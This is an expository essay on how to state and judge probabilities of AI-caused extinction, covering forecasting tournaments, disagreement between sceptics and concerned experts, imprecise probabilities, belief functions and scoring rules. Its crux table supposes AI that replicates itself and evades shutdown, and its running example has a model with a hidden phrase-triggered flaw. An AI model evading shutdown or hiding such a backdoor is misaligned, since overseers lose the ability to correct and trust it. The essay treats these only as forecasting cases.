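The first piece of evidence widens the gap between the two forecasters from 49 percentage points to 78. Their odds differ by a factor of 99 at every stage, because each piece of evidence multiplies both forecasters' odds by the same number. Their probabilities end up close together only because the accumulated evidence pushes both towards certainty. Evidence that is only suggestive can leave two perfectly rational people as far apart as before, or further apart.

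Forecasters can also learn from each other's opinions. Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians with identical priors cannot disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that identical priors are the doubtful assumption in practice. People who publish different figures for D and continue to disagree may therefore have started from different priors, though they may also doubt each other's judgement.

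### The argument that the number reflects the framework

In 2026 a critic of numerical estimates for D argued, from inside Bayesianism, that evidence will not bring the estimates together on any useful timescale. The critic calls a probability "canonical" if it stays the same across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The asteroid estimate qualifies, since routine observations of orbits and small impacts bear directly on it. The case that extinction from AI does not qualify goes roughly as follows:

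1. A framework is like a programming language for theories. It makes some explanations short and others long, and longer explanations get lower priors. In the formal version, each extra bit of length halves the prior.
2. Rival frameworks make different futures simple. Yudkowsky has compared advanced AI to an incoming asteroid, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. A theory in which AI escapes control might be short in the first framework, and one in which institutions keep it in check might be short in the second.
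3. Both kinds of theory fit the history of AI so far. Another year without a catastrophe is about as probable on either, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.
4. Some new evidence moves the frameworks in opposite directions. If a new model finds a great many unknown security flaws, one side may see a dangerous ability and the other a tool for repairing software. The gap between them then wanders instead of steadily closing.
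5. A person's probability for extinction therefore mostly records which framework they use.

Suppose the alarming theories give extinction a probability of 60% and the reassuring ones 1%. If the alarming theories are ten bits shorter in one person's framework, the prior odds in their favour are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1, and that person's overall estimate is about 59.9%. If the reassuring theories are ten bits shorter in another person's framework, the estimate is about 1.1%. The second person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 just to consider the two kinds of theory equally likely. The critic does not conclude that every estimate is acceptable, because the number of bits needed to translate one framework into the other limits how far apart the estimates can be.

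A second part of the argument concerns events such as the "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, so every workable definition will misclassify some futures, and different frameworks will misclassify different ones. This is a fair criticism of some published estimates, but not of D, because extinction by 2100 has a deadline and a fairly clear test.

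One reader objected that aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still use physics to work out what would happen if they saw a moon-sized one approaching. Similarly, the reader said, people who argue about AI risk appeal to models of algorithms, economics and politics, and others challenge those models with everyday facts. The reader thought an ideal reasoner could resolve the dispute using information that already exists, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations atom by atom as they built superintelligent AI.

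The critic answered that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, which the aliens agree on. Even plentiful data doesn't help unless the rival theories give it different probabilities. Two theories can also share an account of today's algorithms and economies and differ only about what comes later. Unlimited computing power does not supply missing evidence, and an ideal reasoner would not know which laws to simulate.

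The last point seems too strong. Yudkowsky and Bostrom do not disagree about the physics of computers and brains, so part of their disagreement must be about what known laws imply, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could make progress on that. Human forecasters cannot, so the practical conclusion may survive. (The critic also says that the two men only illustrate the idea. In the paper in question, Bostrom does not defend a figure for the risk at all, and considers values from 1% to 99%.)

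The third premise has a further problem. A theory could match every astronomical observation to date and add an unknown force that will deflect all large asteroids from now on. The evidence so far is equally likely under that theory and ordinary physics, a likelihood ratio of 1. The asteroid estimate is still stable, because almost everyone would give the unknown force a tiny prior. So a probability depends on the framework only if reasonable people give substantial priors to theories that fit the past equally well but diverge later. They evidently do for AI, but this requirement makes the argument depend heavily on its first two premises and raises the question of whether some of those priors are better than others.

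### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The fourth and fifth premises are partly about how people respond to evidence, which researchers can measure. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups barely changed each other's forecasts.

In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, several participants suggested reasons why so few people had changed their minds. One recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another would have preferred calls over comment threads, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. If they were right, better conversations should have produced more agreement.

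The institute tested this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated online and held regular one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

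The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement, because both groups could state the other's arguments well.

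The lack of change in beliefs is not unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

A commenter on the institute's summary of the project thought the concerned group should have given the result more weight. He suggested that if a long argument fails to persuade a group of intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. Treating other people's opinions as evidence is reasonable, but the sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the concerned group, which included several people with strong public records on short-run questions. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on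 38 early XPT questions, so the tournament doesn't favour either side so far.

### How informative the evidence before 2030 could be

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas, turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and examined four at greater length. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if the event happened. The organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not.

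These answers allow a rough test of the premise that likelihood ratios are near 1. Dividing a forecaster's odds of catastrophe given the event by their original odds gives the likelihood ratio they implicitly assigned to the event. The table shows the ratios calculated from the group medians, using original probabilities of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Probability of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Ratio, concerned | Ratio, sceptics |
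|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 1 | 10 |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 0.6 | 13 |
| A panel chosen by the concerned group accepts a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.06 | 1 |

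The medians in the same row may come from different people, so the ratios are only approximate. They still strongly suggest that evidence short of a catastrophe could distinguish between the theories. A solution to alignment would divide the concerned group's odds by about 16, and a finding of self-replication would multiply the sceptics' odds by 10.

But the participants thought most of these events unlikely, and would barely change their forecasts if the events did not happen. If evaluators do not find the self-replicating abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant drops from 25% to about 23%, a ratio of roughly 0.9, and the median sceptic stays at 0.1%. Six of the questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.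 The premise is therefore close to true for the evidence that most participants expected, even though it is false for the evidence that could arrive.

The results also give some support to the fourth premise. After two deadly AI incidents, the sceptics would be much more worried, while the concerned group's median would fall to 17%. That fall is not robust, because the concerned group's median rose to 37% on the ten-minute version of the question. More often, an event would change one group's forecast but not the other's. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, and the median sceptic's forecast would not move at all if leading alignment researchers changed theirs. Savage's theorem assumes that people agree about what the evidence would mean, which these forecasters often did not.

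The two groups also disagreed about the near future. The concerned group gave the American testing requirement an 80% chance of being introduced, and the sceptics gave it 10%. An outsider who trusted both groups equally should favour the concerned group by 8 to 1 if the government introduces the requirement, and the sceptics by 4.5 to 1 if it does not. Neither group thought the requirement would change the risk, so the outcome would indicate only which group understood AI policy better, and the outsider would still have to decide how far that skill carries over to D. The XPT had found more agreement about the near future, with the most and least worried forecasters giving similar answers to 45 short-run questions.

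The best crux for narrowing the disagreement was the one about self-replication, and it was not very good. For a representative pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, the calculation runs:

1. Blake, a sceptic, starts at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.
2. If evaluators find the abilities, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap grows to about 30.3 points.
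3. If they do not, Blake stays at about 0.20% and Yael drops to 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.
4. Blake gives the finding 15% and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combine these into 22%, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, or 5% less than at the start.

The question narrows the gap mainly if nothing happens, because Yael then becomes less worried. The two of them never meet in the middle.

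The 5% figure is small partly for mathematical reasons. A coherent person's current credence equals the probability-weighted average of the credences they might have later. If the finding has the 31.5% probability that Yael gives it, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. The calculation produces a smaller gap only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely. Similarly, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot coherently assign more than a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or higher. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* observes, if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. The 5% figure also covers only one question. The researchers did not ask what participants would conclude if several surprising things happened together, so nobody knows how much of the gap all the evidence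 before 2030 might close.

Much of the disagreement concerns what happens later. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% probability to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

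The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to assume that the arrival of a more intelligent species is often fatal to others. These are two of the reference classes that gave such different base rates for D. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, also traces the disagreement mainly to different causal models and forecasts rather than different moral values. That fits the critic's claim that the mechanism is in dispute. Evidence can bear on this kind of disagreement, since a causal model predicts the steps leading to an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

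The critic proposes that rival forecasters agree on an observable precursor of catastrophe and, before anyone looks for it, on whether finding it should raise or lower their forecasts. The question about self-replication came close to meeting this standard, but the concerned group split over it. Some thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others thought it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. The group might have been less divided if it had been asked separately about abilities that evaluators detect before a model's release and abilities that people discover only after the model has used them.

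## Saying how much is unknown

The model in example A fails about 10% of its tasks, and Hinton's range for human extinction from AI (example D) starts at 10%. The first figure is supported by a thousand trials, while the second depends on arguments that other well-informed people reject. Someone who sees only "10%" cannot tell which kind of figure it is, and people disagree about whether a probability should show the difference.

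In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for or against it. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower the probability, but "something seems to have increased in either case". If the model in A fails its next ten tasks, its measured success rate drops from 90% to 89.1%, but the weight of the evidence grows. A probability near 50% can mean that there is hardly any evidence, or that there is plenty of evidence and it conflicts.

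Another economist, Frank Knight, drew a related distinction in the same year. People know the probabilities under risk, as in a casino, but not under uncertainty, now often called Knightian uncertainty. Keynes later wrote that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead. By Knight's distinction, A is close to pure risk and D is clearly uncertainty. De Finetti's followers reject the distinction because, they argue, a person's bets reveal a credence in either case. This assumes that people bet as if they had definite credences.

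### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that break this assumption. In one version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the first urn. If these choices revealed their credences, they would be giving red and black each a probability below 50% in the second urn, although one of the two must be drawn.

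A second version uses a single urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others, each blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People make two choices between bets that pay the same prize:

- They can win if the marble is red, or win if it is blue. Many choose red.
- They can win if it is red or yellow, or win if it is blue or yellow. Many choose blue or yellow.

Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's credences in the three colours. The first choice requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *r* + *y* < *b* + *y*, and so *r* < *b*. No credences satisfy both. Ellsberg considered these choices deliberate and orderly. He thought people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest.

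That does not make the choices wise. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that anyone who dislikes the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and will then win with probability 50% whatever the mixture. This works only if the bettor can take either side, and people can't choose whether extinction would be good or bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports another explanation, from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein: people who offer bets in real life often know something the other side doesn't, so the subjects may be applying a suspicion that is sensible in real life but unwarranted in the experiment.

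Some people avoid an urn with an unknown mixture even when not knowing the mixture can only help them. Suppose they draw a ball, put it back, draw again from the same urn, and win if the colours match. With a proportion *p* of red balls, the chance of winning is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 50% for an even mixture and higher for any other. In experiments, people still frequently choose the urn known to have an even mixture. Experiments with Ellsberg's urns therefore show that many people treat probabilities differently when they have little evidence for them, but not whether they should.

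### Two kinds of 50%

Defenders of precise credences can say that the weight of evidence shows in how far new evidence would move a probability. Suppose two models each have a 50% probability of solving their next task. Nobody has tested the first, and the second has solved 99 of 198 tasks. Statisticians describe both cases with a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which spreads probability over the possible success rates. The probability of success on the next task is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. The untested model has Beta(1, 1), the even spread that Laplace assumed. The second model starts from the same distribution and reaches Beta(100, 100) after its 99 successes and 99 failures.

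Now each model solves three tasks in a row:

- The untested model moves from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(4, 1), and its probability of success rises from 50% to 4/5, or 80%.
- The tested model moves from Beta(100, 100) to Beta(103, 100), and its probability rises from 50% to 103/203, or 50.7%.

The second estimate is more resilient, meaning new evidence would move it less. The difference also matters to someone who plans to use a model ten times and learns nothing in between. On the original figures, the probability that all ten attempts fail is 9% for the untested model and 0.12% for the tested one. The untested model's figure is higher because, if the model is bad, it will probably fail every time.

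Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability does not have to indicate how much evidence is behind it. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and the second rests on nobody ever having suggested such a thing. Anyone who wants to know the basis for a "no", or for a probability of 0.001%, can ask. He rejects calls for "meta-probabilities", meaning probabilities about probabilities, because he considers the idea obscure and without a clear meaning outside a few toy cases.

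The example supports Alexander for a single bet on one task, because both models deserve 50% and a bettor needs nothing else. But a person who will see more results, use the model repeatedly or could pay for a test also needs the answer to the follow-up question, which the 50% does not provide. Alexander says that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about coin tosses, and resilience gives that remark a definite meaning. Stating resilience does not require a meta-probability. A forecaster can say what they would believe after a particular piece of news, as participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did. This is possible even for D, where there is no success rate to spread probability over.

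Resilience still differs from weight, because a credence can be resilient merely because the tests are uninformative. If no test of the model in B includes the phrase that triggers its flawed code, a tester's credence will hardly move, however many clean results come in. A forecaster who claims that an estimate is firm should therefore say what evidence could move it. Resilience also doesn't justify the choices in Ellsberg's experiments, since it makes no difference to a single draw.

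### A set of priors instead of one

Imprecise probability represents a person's opinion as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion that the evidence does not rule out. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' theorem.

Suppose a committee's credences that the model in B has a hidden disposition range from 2% to 50%. One clean result from the auditor's test, which catches half of all triggers, lowers the range to between 1% and 33%, and five independent clean results lower it to between 0.06% and 3%. Evidence that the model does have the disposition may first widen the range, as it did for the forecasters who started at 1% and 50%.

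A set of probabilities avoids some of the arbitrary choices behind ignorance priors. The forecaster who could get 25%, 37% or 50% for a doubling time under six months, depending on the scale, can include all three. A set can also account for Ellsberg's choices. The credence in red is exactly 1/3, while the credence in blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff across the set will prefer red to blue, whose probability could be 0. They will also prefer "blue or yellow", whose probability is exactly 2/3, to "red or yellow", whose probability could be as low as 1/3.

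Someone who wants to assume nothing might let the range run from 0 to 1, but ordinary evidence would never narrow it. Probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change, and the probabilities between them still fill the gap after each update. The statistician Peter Walley thought this was the right result for complete ignorance, and advised people to start with slightly narrower ranges. Starting with a range from 2% to 50% solves the problem, but someone has to defend both endpoints. A range for D therefore replaces one questionable number with two, though it at least makes the doubt visible.

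### Information that widens the range

In some cases a person's precise credence becomes imprecise whatever they learn, an effect called dilation. Here is Roger White's puzzle about it, adapted to B. A colleague knows whether the model has the hidden disposition. She writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. She paints over the heads and tails markings so that only the words show, then tosses the coin. It lands with "yes" on top.

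Before the toss, the credence in heads was 50%. Now the coin shows heads only if "yes" is the true answer, so each committee member must give heads the same probability they give the disposition, whether that is 90% or 5%. If the committee's probabilities for the disposition cover the whole range from 0 to 1, so do its new credences in heads. The range would have been just as wide if the coin had landed on "no". The person knew beforehand that either word would replace their precise 50% with this range, even though the word seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed.

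The best reply is that the word is relevant to almost everyone. Seeing it leaves a person's credence in heads unchanged only if their credence in the disposition is exactly 50%. Ten people with ten different precise credences in the disposition would agree about heads before seeing the word and disagree afterward, and none of them would have made a mistake. The members of the committee that represents one person's credences diverge in the same way. I find nothing irrational in that, but dilation does show that the width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence someone has, because here the range grows when the person learns something.

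In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two ways to avoid dilation: using a different updating rule, and banning the sets of priors that produce it.

### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences, because no acceptable rule connects them to action. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. They care only about money, and they know that they will receive two offers in quick succession:

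- The dry bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- The wet bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Together the bets pay $5 whether or not it rains. The dry bet is worth taking on its own if the probability of rain is below 60%, and the wet bet if it is above 40%. Every precise credence meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a precise credence will never refuse both bets. But the range from 10% to 80% extends past both limits. The natural rule for a person with that range lets them take or leave each bet, so they may refuse both and miss a sure $5.

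Elga considers several repairs. The person could act on the midpoint of the range, 45%, and so value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45. But evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45. Alternatively, a rule could require anyone who has refused the dry bet to accept the wet one. Elga replies that the wet bet's payoffs and the person's beliefs about rain are the same whether or not the dry bet was offered first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the wet bet differently.

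One rule escapes the argument, as Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes. It is the worst-case rule that made sense of Ellsberg's choices. A person who follows it and thinks ahead will reason as follows:

1. If they take the dry bet, adding the wet bet guarantees $5. Leaving the dry bet on its own has an expected value of −$5 if the probability of rain is 80%. They will therefore take the wet bet too.
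2. If they refuse the dry bet, the wet bet alone has an expected value of −$7.50 if the probability of rain is 10%. They will refuse it and end up with nothing.
3. They prefer $5 to nothing, so they take both.

The worst-case rule also has a drawback, because it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. In White's coin example, suppose a ticket that pays $100 if the painted coin shows heads will go on sale for $40 after the toss. A person who has not seen the word on top values the ticket at $50 and expects to gain $10 by buying it. Once they have seen the word, their worst-case value for the ticket is $0, so they will not buy it. Under this rule, they should therefore pay up to $10 to avoid seeing the word.

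Bradley and Steele (2014) argue instead, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, that Elga's assumptions are too strong. They defend rules that merely permit a person to refuse both bets. Elga finds this implausible but admits that he has no further argument against it. His case works better as a warning about policy than as a proof about belief. A government with a wide range of estimates for D could reject each of several safety measures because it would waste money on some estimate in the range, even if the whole package would do good on every estimate.

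### Belief and plausibility

A third approach counts the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of the faces. One has a star and two are blank. Three numbers describe the prospect of rolling a star:

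- Belief is 1/6, because one face certainly has a star.
- Plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces certainly do not.
- Probability is 1/3, if the unseen faces resemble the seen ones.

"Belief" here means the strength of the evidence for a claim, not a person's credence. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it shrinks as someone inspects more faces. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the mathematics, and the measures of Belief are called belief functions.

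Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk give a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*]: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and he calculates probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two very different triplets can then produce the 25% that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration gave:

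| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the evidence is mostly against catastrophe. The second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn adds that the concerned group and the sceptics, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. Nobody asked either group for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

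The formula for probability is the weak point, because in the second row it takes the 1-to-3 split in 0.4% of the evidence and applies it to everything unknown. Another common conversion divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives the second expert a probability of 49.9% instead of 25%. Choosing between the conversions raises the problem of ignorance priors again.

To combine two experts, Lohn supposes that they give catastrophe 15% and 20%, and that an analyst considers each only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's figures by 0.3 and counts the remaining 0.7 as ignorance. The triplets are [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Each cell below multiplies one entry from each expert:

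| | Second: for, 0.06 | Second: against, 0.24 | Second: ignorance, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: for, 0.045** | for, 0.0027 | conflict, 0.0108 | for, 0.0315 |
| **First: against, 0.255** | conflict, 0.0153 | against, 0.0612 | against, 0.1785 |
| **First: ignorance, 0.7** | for, 0.0420 | against, 0.1680 | ignorance, 0.4900 |

The cells for catastrophe add up to 0.0762, those against to 0.4077, and the conflict to 0.0261. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.0261, which gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Belief in catastrophe is therefore 7.8%, lower than the experts' original 15% and 20%. It is higher than the reduced figures of 4.5% and 6% because the rule treats the experts as independent sources, but experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, for shared evidence, and this gives a Belief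 of 5.2%.

Discarding the conflict does little harm when there is so little of it, but the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that it can mislead when there is a lot. Suppose one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

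Defenders of Dempster's rule can blame the inputs, since each doctor has declared the other's diagnosis impossible. If each instead gives their favoured diagnosis 98% and leaves 1% for ignorance, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour 1.5%. That result is sensible, but changing the inputs by one percentage point has moved the tumour's figure from 100% to 1.5%. Published figures for D can cause the same problem. If an analyst treats Andreessen's 0% as complete certainty and combines it with Yudkowsky's 95%, Dempster's rule gives extinction a Belief of 0. Yager's rule, an alternative that Lohn also describes, counts conflict as ignorance. Belief in extinction would still be 0, but its Plausibility would be 95%, so the disagreement would remain visible. Lohn accepts that the variety of methods is an important shortcoming, and warns that experts' triplets deserve as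 much scepticism as their probabilities.

### When a choice needs one number

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the probability *p* of a disaster that costs 100. It is worth buying if 0.5 × *p* × 100 is more than 1, which means *p* is above 2%. Someone who estimates *p* at 5% would buy it, and knowing how resilient that estimate is helps them decide when. It may be better to wait if a cheap study could easily move the estimate below 2%, but waiting is pointless if nothing is likely to move it.

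A range of estimates shows whether the disagreement affects the decision. If the reasonable estimates run from 5% to 25%, the measure is worth buying at any of them, so nobody has to choose among them. If they run from 0.1% to 25%, the decision depends on which estimates are better.

A regulator can use Belief and Plausibility to set the burden of proof. One rule might withdraw a model from sale only if Belief in a dangerous flaw rises above 5%. Another might allow its release only if Plausibility falls below 5%. An untested model, with the triplet [0, 0, 1], would stay on sale under the first rule but could not go on sale under the second. The regulator could not tell from a probability of 50% whether the model was untested or whether half of all similar models had turned out to be dangerous.

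A government given a range of 0.1% to 25% for *p* still has to decide whether to buy the safety measure. Its decision amounts to treating *p* as above 2% if it buys and below 2% if it refuses, but reveals nothing more exact. An insurer has to be more specific because each policy it sells has one price, although it can keep a range in mind and charge more to sell cover than it would pay to buy it.

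Under the worst-case rule, the government would use 25%, so whoever gave the highest estimate would determine the policy. Adding one forecaster with a higher estimate could double the amount worth spending without any new evidence about AI. The government could instead take a weighted average of the estimates, but the result would again be a single probability. Equal weights on 0.1% and 25% give about 12.6%, and weights of nine to one in favour of the lower figure give about 2.6%.

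## What calibration and scoring can test

A government that averages several estimates of the probability of extinction from AI (example D) has to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. The obvious guide is each forecaster's record on questions that have since been resolved.

Calibration is the simplest thing to check in a forecaster's record. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 30% likely occur about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Being calibrated across many different probabilities takes skill, but if 30% of the questions in a tournament turn out "yes", a person who answers 30% to every question without reading any of them is also perfectly calibrated. Tournaments therefore also score each forecast.

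### Scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 if the event occurs and 1.20 if it does not. Lower is better on both scores, and a forecaster's result is the average over all questions.

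Some scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their credences. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome. A forecaster whose credence is 30% and who reports *q* has an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − *q*) + 0.7*q*, or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is lowest when *q* is 0%. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists the Brier and logarithmic scores as strictly proper.

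For a forecaster with credence *p* who reports *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is 0 only if *q* = *p*. The expected logarithmic score is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

Its slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*, so the minimum is again at *q* = *p*.

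The Brier and logarithmic scores differ greatly on small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% but reports 0.01% worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.0001, the same as someone who believes 50% but reports 51%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error about 180 times as much as the second. If an event occurs after a forecaster gave it 0%, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite.

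### Being calibrated and being informative

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out. An analyst first groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each group and how often the events in it occurred, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall base rate. It measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by 1 minus the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

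The table compares three forecasters on questions with a base rate of 30%. The second says 10% on two thirds of the questions and 70% on the rest, and the events occur at exactly those rates. The third sorts the questions the same way but says 0% instead of 10% and 100% instead of 70%.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
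| 10% or 70% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0% or 100% | 0.037 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.167 |

The 0.08 is 2/3 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 1/3 × (0.7 − 0.3)². The third forecaster is badly overconfident but still beats the first, because the gain in resolution outweighs the loss in reliability. Under the logarithmic score, the third forecaster comes last, because a tenth of the events they called impossible occurred and the penalty for that is infinite. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score can be divided in a similar way, so the distinction between calibration and resolution does not depend on squaring the errors.

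In example A, we can use resolution to choose between descriptions of the next task. The model solved 900 of 1,000 tasks overall, but only 60 of the 100 that required a web browser. Someone who gives every task 90% has a Brier score of 0.09 on this record, while someone who gives browser tasks 60% and the others 93.3% has a better score of 0.08. Both are calibrated on this record, and new trials would show whether the finer division still scores better.

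### Equal stakes

A single forecast of 30% cannot be calibrated, because the frequency of one event is either 0 or 1. Even a hundred such forecasts test calibration only roughly. If the true probability is 30% each time and the events are independent, there is about a 96% chance that 21 to 39 of them will occur.

Calibration also depends on which set of forecasts is scored. The person who gives 90% to every task is calibrated on all 1,000 but very overconfident on the browser tasks. Suppose a forecaster with a thousand calibrated predictions about elections adds one about extinction. Whether they say 1% or 99%, the new forecast would change the average error of the whole set by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The set would look calibrated either way, so its calibration is no evidence about the extinction forecast.

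Höltgen starts from a definition that works for any finite set. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the prediction for event *i*, and let *y<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The predictions are calibrated on the set if

Σ*p<sub>i</sub>* = Σ*y<sub>i</sub>*.

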